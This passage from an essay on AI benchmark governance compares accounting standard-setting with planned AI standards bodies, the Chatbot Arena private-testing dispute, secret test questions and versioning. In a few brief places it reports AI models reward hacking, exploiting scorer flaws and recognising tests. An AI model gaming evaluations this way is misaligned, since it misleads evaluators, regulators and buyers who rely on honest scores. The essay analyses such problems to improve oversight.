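| Adding the project | July 2006 | Simple majority at a public meeting |
| Discussion paper | March 2009 | Optional for major projects, but the board must explain why it skips one; normally at least 120 days for comment |
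| Draft standard | August 2010 | Compulsory; normally at least 120 days for comment |
| Second draft | May 2013 | Depends on how far the board has moved from the first draft; normally at least 90 days |
| Final standard | January 2016 | Supermajority, with published reasons and dissents |
| Effective date | January 2019 | Must leave time to prepare |
| Later review | Public questions in June 2025 | Normally starts within five years of the effective date |

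The three consultations drew more than 1,700 letters, which changed the result. Companies objected that the 2010 draft was complicated and made them guess too often whether they would renew a lease. The 2013 draft needed less guesswork, but its two ways of recording the cost brought new complaints. The final standard has a single approach for companies that rent, with exemptions for short leases and cheap items such as laptops. Thirteen of the board's 14 members voted for it. Wei-Guo Zhang voted against, and the board published the dissent with the standard.

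A new standard needs nine votes if the board has 14 members and eight if it has 13 or fewer. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. A smaller board finds it harder to approve one, since eight votes are 62% of a board of 13 but 80% of a board of ten.

The IFRS Foundation lets board members discuss technical matters in private, but only in groups too small to block a standard. On a board of 14, the limit is five. Without this rule, six members could agree in private to stop a change, and the public debate would not affect the outcome.

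Members vote on a standard as a whole and cannot dissent from a single paragraph. The Foundation deliberately makes dissent difficult, and members who vote against a standard must explain why. When the board reads comment letters, it is supposed to weigh the evidence in them rather than count them as votes. The Foundation acknowledges that investors may write too few letters, so the board has to seek their views through surveys and meetings. An AI committee would probably receive too few letters from buyers and have to do the same.

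Smaller changes have a quicker route. The board can bundle minor improvements into one draft, with at least 90 days for comment, as long as none of them changes a principle. The Foundation's rule of thumb is that if the board needs several meetings to agree, the problem is probably too fundamental for this route. A separate interpretations committee explains how existing standards apply to unfamiliar cases, and it also asks for public comment. AI assessors make similar rulings when they decide whether a model solved a task or exploited a flaw in the scorer, but few have a public procedure for doing so.

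The trustees' Due Process Oversight Committee oversees this process and, before the board issues a major standard, reviews whether the board followed the required steps. The committee has its own staff and meets in public. The Foundation posts formal complaints on its website with the complainant's name. The board can't finish the disputed phase of a project until the committee or the trustees have dealt with the complaint.

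The committee's powers are narrow, however. It cannot overrule the board on accounting, and a breach of procedure does not invalidate a standard that the board has already issued. It also does not currently intend to verify the information the board gives it, because the process is so open. These limits prevent a company that lost a technical argument from reopening it as a complaint about procedure, but they also mean that a company that has found a real technical mistake has to persuade the same board that made it.

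### Slowness, lobbying and political pressure

The lease standard took nine and a half years to produce and another three to take effect. Work on the insurance contracts standard began in 1997, and companies first had to apply it in 2023. Even updating the Handbook was slow. The IFRS Foundation (2026) published its proposals for comment in December 2024, received 39 letters, and issued the new edition on 30 April 2026. According to the German standard-setter DRSC (2026), the new edition made no fundamental changes.

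That period could be several times as long as an AI test stays useful. But the board can move faster when a matter is narrow and urgent. It can cut the comment period to as little as 30 days if the oversight committee approves, or further if three quarters of the trustees approve. In April 2020, when landlords were reducing rents because of the pandemic, the board gave the public 14 days to comment on an exception to IFRS 16 and issued it the following month. AI committees could reasonably adopt a similarly fast process as their normal one, and review each change after months instead of years.

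Lobbying is harder to assess. Companies that prepare accounts have the staff to write long letters, and they have a reason to object to a rule that increases their reported debt. In the lease project, some of their complaints were valid and led to a better standard. An AI developer that objects to a test may also be the first to notice a fault in it. Publishing the letters helps because rivals and academics can then answer them.

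Political pressure did more damage in October 2008. Banks were losing money on assets they had to value at market prices, and European governments wanted to let them stop, which American rules allowed in rare circumstances. The European Commission was ready to change the standard for Europe by law if the board did not. The trustees let the board skip public consultation, and on 13 October it issued an amendment that allowed banks to reclassify some assets and value them differently. Two board members dissented. The European Union adopted the amendment two days later.

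Banks could backdate the switch to 1 July, before the worst of the crash. Deutsche Bank avoided €845 million of losses in the third quarter this way and reported a pre-tax profit of €93 million. The board had allowed the switch and the backdating without publishing a draft or hearing comments. The published dissents were almost the only normal safeguard that outsiders could still see.

Under the current Handbook, the board can't skip a comment period entirely, so repeating this would break its own rules. But the European Union's leverage came from its power to stop using the standard, and no procedure can remove that power. Ministers also had a fair claim to decide what European law should be during a banking crisis, since they, unlike accountants, answer to voters. Changing European law in their own name and leaving the board's method alone would have been cleaner.

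### Who makes methods for AI now

Several kinds of body already write methods for assessing AI, or the standards that shape them. The most formal is the joint AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. National standards bodies propose drafts and vote on them, with one vote per country. At the main ballot, two thirds of the participating members that vote must support a draft, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. If only participating members vote, a draft therefore needs three quarters of their votes.

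The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission has accepted a standard, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Companies therefore have good reason to join the committees that write the standards. The work missed its first deadline, in April 2025. That October, the two bodies agreed to speed it up by letting some standards go straight from a successful public enquiry to publication, without the check of a separate final vote.

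Most standards are slow to start. To speed this up, staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have since 2025 collected outside views and written "zero drafts", early texts on subjects such as testing and documentation, which they then offer to standards organisations. NIST can strongly influence where a standard starts, but it does not control the final vote.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, develops benchmarks in working groups. Companies that make AI hardware help write the rules of its MLPerf speed tests and review each other's submissions before publication. This arrangement works well when competitors want to catch each other cheating, but it would work less well for a safety test if every participating company preferred an easy one.

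National AI institutes decide on their own methods without an outside vote and can move quickly. They don't necessarily want to make those methods binding on others. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) sets out a plan to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and states that the institute does not want to mandate requirements.

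| Body | Who decides | Draft and comment | Voting rule | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IASB | Up to 14 individual experts | Public draft, normally at least 120 days | Eight or nine votes | Normally begins within five years |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies | Twelve-week ballot | Two thirds for, at most a quarter against | At least every five years |
| CEN-CENELEC | European national standards bodies | Public enquiry, normally 12 weeks | Votes weighted by population | At least every five years |
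| NIST zero drafts | A standards organisation, later | Comments on early texts | None of its own | Up to the standards organisation |
| MLCommons | Working groups of members | Varies by group | Mostly consensus | New versions of each benchmark |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own staff and management | No fixed period | None | At its discretion |

DeltaScience divides its assessment work among a release authority, task authors and test operators. Task authors cannot release their own tasks, and operators cannot quietly rewrite a task because a model did unexpectedly badly on it. A small assessor that could not assemble 14 experts could still divide its work this way. This division does not replace a public draft or a voting rule, because the release authority can still make a bad decision alone.

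### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would combine several of these jobs. It began as a proposal published on 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later required to deploy a model in the United States. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also coordinate a slowdown across the industry if models became too dangerous.

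Hassabis wanted independent technical experts on the board, oversight by the federal government, and funding mostly from industry. He based this design on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers.

The Trump administration was considering something similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Officials had recently imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models for a time, and OpenAI had changed one of its own models before release at their request. Both companies considered these interventions excessive and wanted more predictable rules. Bessent's plan would have given technology companies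 and Wall Street firms a larger role in setting safety standards together, so the companies being assessed would have shared influence over the method with some of their biggest customers.

That version stalled when a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia in a Chinese summary of the same reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did any more.

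On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the tentative name Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). As far as public reports show, the group was still only a plan in early December.

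SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also work out how developers should fulfil their earlier voluntary promises. According to 李, its founders had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would divide that work with the US government's testing centre. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, although the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. METR might need a certificate from SAFA, so Barnes would have to stay out of decisions about who gets one.

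A few days later, six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House accord on independent audits and internal controls. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took the accord as a sign that the United States would stick with self-regulation.

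### What public supervision adds to FINRA

FINRA is a poor precedent for a body without government oversight. The law requires brokers who deal with the public to join it. FINRA files proposed rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them, takes comments, and can reject most of them before they take effect. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling one firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

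FINRA's board also has more public members than industry members. The Council on Foreign Relations reports a worry about "composition drift", in which the public members' interests may change until they no longer put the public first. A board can therefore become less balanced without any change in its rules. Outsiders still have some protection if this happens, because the SEC can reject a rule that the board has passed.

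The September plan for SAFA would keep the industry body but remove the SEC, so nobody outside the body could refuse a bad rule. SAFA would also find it hard to make a reluctant developer take part, since no law would require membership. Competitors who agree on when to release products risk breaking antitrust law, and public supervision reduces that risk.

Supporters still have a serious case. A body with industry money could afford to hire some of the few people who understand frontier models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis arguing that large-scale testing also needs a great deal of computing power, which the companies own. A committee of developers could agree on a test in weeks, while Congress might take years. Its founders would presumably give it access to unreleased models, whereas outside assessors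 now have to negotiate access case by case. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) favours independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. The accounting board's experience in 2008 is a reason to take that concern about political control seriously, but a private body would not be independent either if the companies it assesses wrote its rules.

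Critics' main worry is capture, in which a regulated industry gains control of its regulator. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. As a competitor, he has an obvious interest in the matter, but the structure makes the accusation plausible. Established companies can afford expensive tests that a small rival cannot, so a strict rule could benefit them even if they believed in it. A lax rule could also benefit them by giving a reassuring certificate to models that need more work.

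SAFA would also lack a public mandate. Three companies would choose how much danger everybody else should accept, and nobody outside them could vote them out. The Council on Foreign Relations expects allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to resist an American body with industry funding. It also points out that the public would not trust tests that covered only what companies and security agencies fear and left out jobs, privacy and inequality.

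The Council's remedy is to use only neutral, non-industry money for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", and to have developers pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons. This is stricter than in accounting, where the IFRS Foundation accepts contributions from the big accounting firms. The stricter rule seems justified because SAFA has only three founders, and they would be the first companies to take its tests. Testing takes most of the money, so the share that needs neutral funding is fairly small.

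The September reports leave most of the other design choices open. They give SAFA's likely functions and some candidates for its leadership, but no comment period, voting rule or right of appeal. The founders could easily borrow these from the accounting board. They could give outsiders a majority of the votes, publish dissents, and let a separate committee hear complaints. If developers had seats, the founders would also have to check whether they could block changes without a majority. On a board of 14 that needed nine votes for a change, developers with six seats could block any new test by voting together.

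SAFA plans to define which models count as "frontier" and need assessment, a contentious decision it will have to make before it tests anything. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, but could come under SAFA's rules if their models became capable enough. The definition will determine which of its founders' competitors have to pay for tests and wait for the results. Publishing a draft and answering Cohere's objections in public would let outsiders judge SAFA's reasons. Gomez's accusation will be much harder to dismiss if SAFA doesn't publish the definition until launch day.

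## What to publish about a method and what to keep secret

A methodology body has to decide separately how much to reveal about its rules and how much about its questions. Similarly, a school can publish its marking scheme at any time but has to keep next week's exam paper secret. The problem is harder in AI assessment because developers train models on text from across the internet, which may include test questions.

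### The argument for publishing a method

The case for publishing a method depends on three claims: a result means little to people who don't know the method, outsiders can check or contest only what they can see, and a published rule binds the body that wrote it. Each claim needs some qualification, so together they don't show that a methodology body should publish everything.

METR's time horizon for GPT-5.4 supports the claim about results, because a reader who saw only the first estimate could not have known how much of it came from reward hacking. But many people use results sensibly without reading the method. A family can rely on a car's crash-test stars without reading the test protocol, because the protocol is published and engineers, insurers and rival manufacturers have read it.

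This partly answers the objection that few readers check methods. One competent critic may be enough, but some methods may not get even one. If one reader in a thousand checks a method, a ranking with 100,000 readers would get about 100 checks, while a specialist test with 200 readers would have an 82% chance of getting none. Publication therefore protects famous tests better than obscure ones, and a body that runs an obscure test should probably pay someone to review it.

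Outsiders can contest a method much more easily when it is public. They can sometimes contest what they haven't been shown, through leaks or careful statistics, but this is slow and expensive. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) could recheck MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, because its questions and answers were public. They estimated that 6.49% of the questions contained errors, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined.

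The weakest argument for publishing a method is that a published rule binds its author. A body can break its own published rule without consequence unless somebody notices and cares. Publication does make a breach easier to prove, and it gives the body a text to cite against the companies it assesses. But it can also give a poor method more authority than it deserves, because a long technical document with open-source code looks rigorous even if the test measures the wrong thing. All of these problems came up in the 2025 dispute over Chatbot Arena.

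### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Software turns the votes into a score for each model, and a model that leads another by 50 points beats it about 57% of the time. The operator, now called Arena, published the ranking code and some of the data when it was called LMArena.

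*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on LMArena's ranking, an interest they disclosed. In November 2024 the researchers had asked LMArena why one of Cohere's models appeared so rarely, and learned that some companies were testing several private versions of a model at once. They then collected a sample of comparisons from January to March 2025 and counted 27 private models from Meta before the release of Llama 4, ten from Google and none from university labs.

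Companies did not have to publish the scores of these private models. A company could test many versions, release the best and withdraw the rest. This can inflate a result even when the versions are identical, because the limited number of votes leaves some chance error in each score, and the highest of several scores is probably too high. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

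The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance easily explains the gap. But a company that keeps the higher score is exploiting that chance. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high. A company can gain more by choosing between versions that really differ. Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The researchers' simulation gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary box in the same paper still gives about 100 points from ten.

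Meta's entry caused a separate argument. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds, without naming Meta, that the model the company made public after 27 private tests reached second place. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". It released more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the openly available version of the model to the Arena and promised to update its rules. Because LMArena had published its policy, it could criticise Meta's interpretation of it, but the policy was too loose to prevent the problem.

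LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the research. LMArena argues that the researchers chose the spread of scores in their simulation, so the results measured nothing about the real ranking. It estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It also said that any developer could enter as many versions as the system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models that year.

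LMArena is right that fresh votes remove the effect of luck. Its answer on deliberate selection is weaker, because a version that suits Arena voters better than the others will keep that advantage however many people vote. LMArena considers this a benefit, because developers learn which of their models people prefer. But a buyer who sees one score can't tell whether the company made one attempt or 27. Willison made a similar complaint about LMArena's first reply, in which it stressed that it publishes only the released model's score. That rule doesn't stop a company from using the scores to choose which model to release.

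The two sides also disagree about whether outsiders could have known about the testing. LMArena points out that it published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But in the same reply, it promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy did not. No published rule or list showed how many versions each company had tested.

Retired models were also hard to trace. LMArena had cut 205 of the 243 models to almost no comparisons, but its official list of retired models had only 47 names. Singh and colleagues argue that these cuts hurt open models most. The difference was modest, with about 88% of models with downloadable weights retired, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. The two sides also disagree about the share of data that went to open models, but their figures are close when they count the same categories. LMArena's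 figure is 40.9%, and the researchers' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

LMArena adopted some of the researchers' recommendations. The table compares them with the current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives private results to the developer, who can withdraw a model during testing |
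| Set a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time | Several versions allowed, with no stated number |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena lists possible reasons for retirement but sets no shares |
| Choose comparisons to reduce uncertainty, without favouring large companies | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments; the scoring corrects for uneven sampling |
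| List every retired model | Public list |

Arena now makes developers confirm in writing that a model with an early public score is identical to the one they will release, which addresses the Llama 4 problem. It also marks a score as "preliminary" if the model was first tested anonymously. Arena introduced this label on 18 September 2025, according to its public *Leaderboard Changelog*. LMArena originally promised a label only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel, and said it would remove the label after 2,000 fresh votes. The label now covers more models, but the policy requires only "enough" fresh votes to remove it, so outsiders can't check whether Arena removed it too soon.

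LMArena, now called Arena, has also weakened a promise to share data. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, from mid-2025, committed it to sharing all the votes behind the public ranking from 1 July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce the scores. The next available version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, mentions only "a fraction of the data", as does the current policy. Arena still tells readers that anyone can audit the ranking with public data. Outsiders who kept the old text can see the change but can't make Arena honour the earlier promise. They have another reason to want firm rules, because Arena has sold evaluations to AI developers since September 2025, so companies on its ranking can be its customers.

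### Why some questions have to stay secret

Publishing a test's questions can ruin the test. If a developer trains a model on them, even by accident, a high score may show only that the model has memorized the answers. This problem, called contamination, is common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of the 31 models it examined.

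Developers can also train a model to do well on a test without having it memorise the answers. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Chatbot Arena. The copy with no Arena data beat a rival model in 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, while the copy with 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The improvement did not carry over to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where the score fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses a judge model instead of human voters, so it can't show what would happen on the real ranking. That objection is fair as to the size of the effect, but the experiment still shows how access to test material can raise one score without making a model better at other things.

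Some tests contain dangerous information. For example, a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may need correct answers about how to build one. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada recommends withholding such information, along with techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards and any questions that developers might train on. Withholding a few questions may not be enough, because developers can use the published ones to generate many similar questions for training. The department therefore expects that evaluators will need to withhold a large proportion, though it considers the exact amount an open question. Artificial Analysis, for example, has been moving towards private tests.

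The reasons for keeping test questions secret don't justify hiding the rules. LMArena could have announced that Meta was testing 27 versions without revealing any prompts. But outsiders can't correct secret questions the way Gema and colleagues corrected MMLU's. Assessors therefore have to decide how much publishing their procedures can make up for keeping the questions secret.

### A model of how tests wear out

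Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, try to put this choice into mathematics. They start from the idea that a score is an imperfect signal of a system's real quality:

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

Here *s* is the score and *q* is the quality people want to know but can't observe. Systematic bias, such as the advantage a model gets from having seen the questions, is *ξ*. Random error is *ε*, and *B* is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well it can tell systems apart. The formula divides random error by validity, so halving a test's validity doubles the random error in its scores.

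Validity comes from individual questions. A question is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best current models, because a question that every model or no model can answer can't distinguish between them. Contamination also makes a question less useful. For each question, Esposito and Zhang multiply a measure of how well its difficulty matches current models by 1 − *z*, where *z* runs from 0 for a question nobody has seen or prepared for to 1 for a fully exposed one. *B* is the weighted sum of these products.

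A second equation describes how validity changes from one period to the next:

*B* in the next period = [1 − *δ*(*c*, *z*)] × *B* now + *A*(*H*, *I*, *a*)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *δ* | The share of validity that the test loses in a period |
| *c* | The ability of the best current models |
| *z* | Exposure of the questions, which rises when the body publishes them |
| *A* | New validity from fresh or improved questions |
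| *H* | Access to experts who can write hard questions |
| *I* | Money and effort spent on renewal |
| *a* | Accountability, which rises with procedural transparency and independence from the companies under test |

Suppose a test starts the year with a validity of 100 points, loses 30% of that during the year and gains 20 points from new questions. It ends the year at 90. If publishing the questions raises the loss to 50%, it ends at 70. If the body keeps the questions secret but publishes its procedures, and the resulting scrutiny raises the yearly gain to 25 points, the test ends at 95. If these rates continue for many years, validity settles at the yearly gain divided by the rate of loss, which is about 67 in the original case, 40 with published questions and 83 with published procedures.

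Esposito and Zhang conclude that the two kinds of transparency have opposite effects on validity, so a body should keep the questions in current use secret and publish almost everything else. They want regulators who rely on a benchmark to require disclosure of how difficult its questions are, whether anyone has tested for contamination, who wrote the hardest questions and how much they earned, and the date of its last substantive update.

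This conclusion is plausible, but the model doesn't provide evidence for it. The conclusion follows from Esposito and Zhang's assumptions that exposure speeds up the loss and accountability speeds up renewal, and they don't measure either effect. Their only new data concern the pay of more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a platform that hires experts for AI work. Workers' premium over their usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher on the hardest quarter of tasks than on the easiest quarter. That supports the claim that good question-writers are scarce, but not the claims about transparency.

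The model also leaves out the benefit that outsiders can find wrong answers in published questions. If correcting them raised validity enough, publication could help a test on balance, especially one with as many errors as MMLU's virology section. The model also leaves out a risk of publishing procedures, since a developer who knows a judge model's exact prompt could train its own model to write answers that the judge scores highly. A body might reasonably publish the scoring criteria at once and withhold the judge's exact prompt until the test is retired.

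### The minimum to publish

Two recent documents from government bodies give a good basis for a minimum list. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first full guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends practices for outside evaluators. The Network brings together bodies from nine countries and the European Union, and it completed the guidance in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The other document, the Canadian note, sets out what evaluators should share and with whom.

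The Network's guidance covers automated tests, in which software or a judge model scores the answers. It leaves out tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards and studies of whether AI helps people do harm, which are some of the assessments that matter most for safety. It also often recommends that evaluators document something without recommending that they publish it, so an evaluator could follow much of the advice and keep the records private. The Canadian note is clearer, since its default is to maximise transparency. Neither document recommends publishing who can change the method. The last row of the table adds this, along with some of Esposito and Zhang's proposals.

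| Subject | What to publish | What may stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision the test should inform, and the users and settings it covers | Nothing |
| Quality measured | A precise definition, what it leaves out, and why the tasks measure it | Nothing |
| Tasks | Number, source, date, languages, difficulty and how experts checked them | Questions and answers |
| System and settings | Model version, host, reasoning effort, prompts, and whether safeguards were on | Prompts that defeat safeguards |
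| Scoring | Formula, judge model and criteria, and how often the judge agreed with people | Answer key; perhaps the judge's exact prompt for a time |
| Preparation | Settings tried and rejected, and which questions the evaluator used to choose between them | The questions |
| Limits | Uncertainty, known faults, signs of cheating, and signs that the model recognised the test | Transcripts that reveal questions |
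| Interests | Funding and other ties to the developer | Nothing |
| Upkeep | Who can change the method, current version, last update, contamination checks and change notices | Nothing |

The row on preparation matters because evaluators often try several prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. If they choose the settings that score highest on the final questions, they make the same mistake as a company that picks the luckiest of its private models. The Network recommends splitting the questions into separate groups, with two to five questions for exploring, about 70–80% of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% kept unseen until the final scoring. With a large test, the tuning share can be smaller. A reader needs to know how the evaluator made this split, because a score from the tuning questions will probably be too high.

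Different readers can receive different amounts of detail. The Canadian note distinguishes the general public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer of the system. If an evaluator finds a way to make a model explain how to build a weapon, the developer needs the exact prompt to fix it, and a government institute may need it to check the finding. The public can learn that the weakness exists, how the evaluator tested for it and how often the attack worked, as long as these details don't give away the technique.

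### How to vouch for secret questions

A body that keeps its test questions secret asks outsiders to trust that the questions exist, that they are good and that nobody changed them to suit a particular company. It can offer some proof by publishing a digital fingerprint, or hash, of the file of questions when it finishes writing the test. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. An auditor who later sees the questions can use the hash to check that they are the originals.

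A developer could guess a short question, calculate its fingerprint and see whether it matches. To prevent this, the body adds a long random number, called a salt, to each question before calculating the fingerprint.

A fingerprint can show that a test has not changed, but not that the test is good. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) proposes a way to check quality as well. In its protocol, NoCherry, the body first registers a salted fingerprint for every question with several independent servers. A public network that neither the body nor its auditors control produces a new random number every few seconds. A number produced after registration determines which questions the body must reveal. Anybody with the revealed questions and the servers' receipts can check that the body revealed the right ones, and a missing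 question counts as a failure.

The chance of finding a problem depends mainly on how many questions are faulty. If a test has *n* questions, *k* of them faulty, and the body reveals *m*, the chance that the sample includes at least one faulty question is 1 − C(*n* − *k*, *m*)/C(*n*, *m*), where C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* questions from *n*. Suppose the body reveals 100 questions from a test of 1,000. If one question is faulty, the sample has a 10% chance of including it. The chance of including at least one faulty question rises to 65% if ten are faulty and to more than 99% if 50 are. The chance of finding a fault may be lower, because reviewers may not recognise it.

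A dishonest body could register the same test five times in secret and show only the draw that looked best. With ten faulty questions, this would cut the chance of a faulty one appearing from 65% to 12%. Karamuk and colleagues address this by having the auditor agree on a name for the test in advance. Each server accepts only one registration under that name, and the auditor later checks directly with the servers what they received. This works only if at least one of the required servers is honest.

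The protocol can't show what the body left out. If a company persuaded the body to drop every question its model failed, the remaining questions might all be excellent, so a sample of them would look fine. Sampling also uses up questions, since those made public are no longer safe to use in the test. A confidential audit partly avoids both problems. An auditor can read the whole set, compare it with the published description and ask about rejected questions, then report the number of faults without revealing the text. But the public has to trust the auditor, so the auditor's ties to developers matter. For readers who can't see the real questions, the Canadian note suggests describing how experts created and checked them, perhaps with invented examples of the same type.

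An outside custodian can hold the secret questions so that neither the developer nor the people who rank its models can leak them. The Canadian note recommends giving this job to impartial third parties, including the Network's members. A custodian can also use the secret questions to check a partly public test. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 70% on secret ones of equal difficulty, contamination is a likely explanation.

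But the custodian still has to put the questions to the model. Developers normally run their best models on their own computers, so every question passes through the company under test. A contract can forbid the company from keeping the questions, but it may not prevent an accidental leak. Trask and colleagues tried a technical solution with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model from Google DeepMind, and private questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons. They put both into a secure enclave, a computing environment that encrypts everything in its memory and produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Both sides can check the fingerprint before sending anything in. The enclave prevented Google from reading the questions and the evaluators from copying the model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used the same approach with its own secret prompts about harmful content.

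Trask and colleagues explain that breaking the enclave's protection would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to work together. In this case the cloud provider, Google, also owned the model, so the protection depended heavily on the chip makers and on the software having no serious flaws. An evaluator could reduce this conflict of interest by using another company's cloud, if the developer agreed to put its model there. The evaluator also receives only aggregate results in this design, so a secure test may be harder to correct. The Network advises evaluators to read transcripts because totals can hide software faults and cheating.

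A body can also publish old questions once it has stopped using them. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) proposes a platform called PeerBench, where reviewers would rate each test's quality and their ratings would determine its weight. Each model would take each test only once, after which the test would be retired and published. Outsiders could then check past scores against the actual questions, though perhaps too late for a customer who had already bought the model. The platform would need a steady supply of new questions, which are expensive if Esposito and Zhang are right about the shortage of experts. Publishing old questions doesn't suit tests about weapons, because the questions remain dangerous after the test is retired. For those, a confidential audit is probably the most that the public can expect.

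## Version numbers, dates and retired methods

Readers can't make much use of a published method if they can't tell which version of it produced a score. When Arena scaled back its promise to share data, only people who had kept the old policy could see the change. Version labels prevent this kind of confusion if the methodology body applies them strictly.

### What a version label promises

A body that labels a method "version 2.1" identifies it as fixed and dated. The body also commits to letting readers find out which version came before and what changed, and to keeping the label on every result produced under version 2.1, even after later versions appear.

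Keeping a version of a test fixed means fixing the software and other materials it relies on as well as its rules. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI agents can carry out long tasks on an ordinary computer. An agent's score can change when somebody fixes a task, updates a website used in the test, edits the test software or changes the copy of the operating system that a cloud provider supplies. Each release therefore has a manifest, a list that fixes the exact version of all these parts. To correct something, the maintainers write a new manifest and leave the old one unchanged. They allow comparisons only within a single release, and they used the release labelled by date as v2026.06.24 for their own experiments.

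The label can also identify the judge model. *ROSE* (2026), a method for scoring the database queries that AI models write, adds the judge's name and release month to every score. A score from OpenAI's o3 model carries the tag "o3-2504", for April 2025. When the maintainers change the judge, they keep the earlier scores under their original tag.

### Why the date matters

A body that fixes its rules before it sees any results cannot choose the rules to suit them. In the invented index of Systems X and Y, anybody who already knew the four scores could pick the winner by setting the first weight at 45% or 44%, while somebody who set the weight a month earlier could only guess which system it would favour.

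*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 AI models on Australian medical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds and for whom. The plan, written on 10 July before any model took the test, set a pass mark of 90%. The leading model would pass if its whole 95% confidence interval lay above the mark and fail if the whole interval lay below it. If the interval included the mark, Epstein would have to write more questions. On 7 September, after seeing the results of version 1.2, Epstein raised the mark to 95%, saying that an error rate of one in ten is too high for rules that decide a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine.

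This is a good reason, but it applied equally in July. The plan was also to abandon the project after a pass, so the higher mark made the project more likely to continue. The change made no difference to the verdict on the current figures. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, scored 92.7%, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%, which includes both marks. Readers can check this, and can question the order of events, because Epstein published both marks, the reason for the change and its date.

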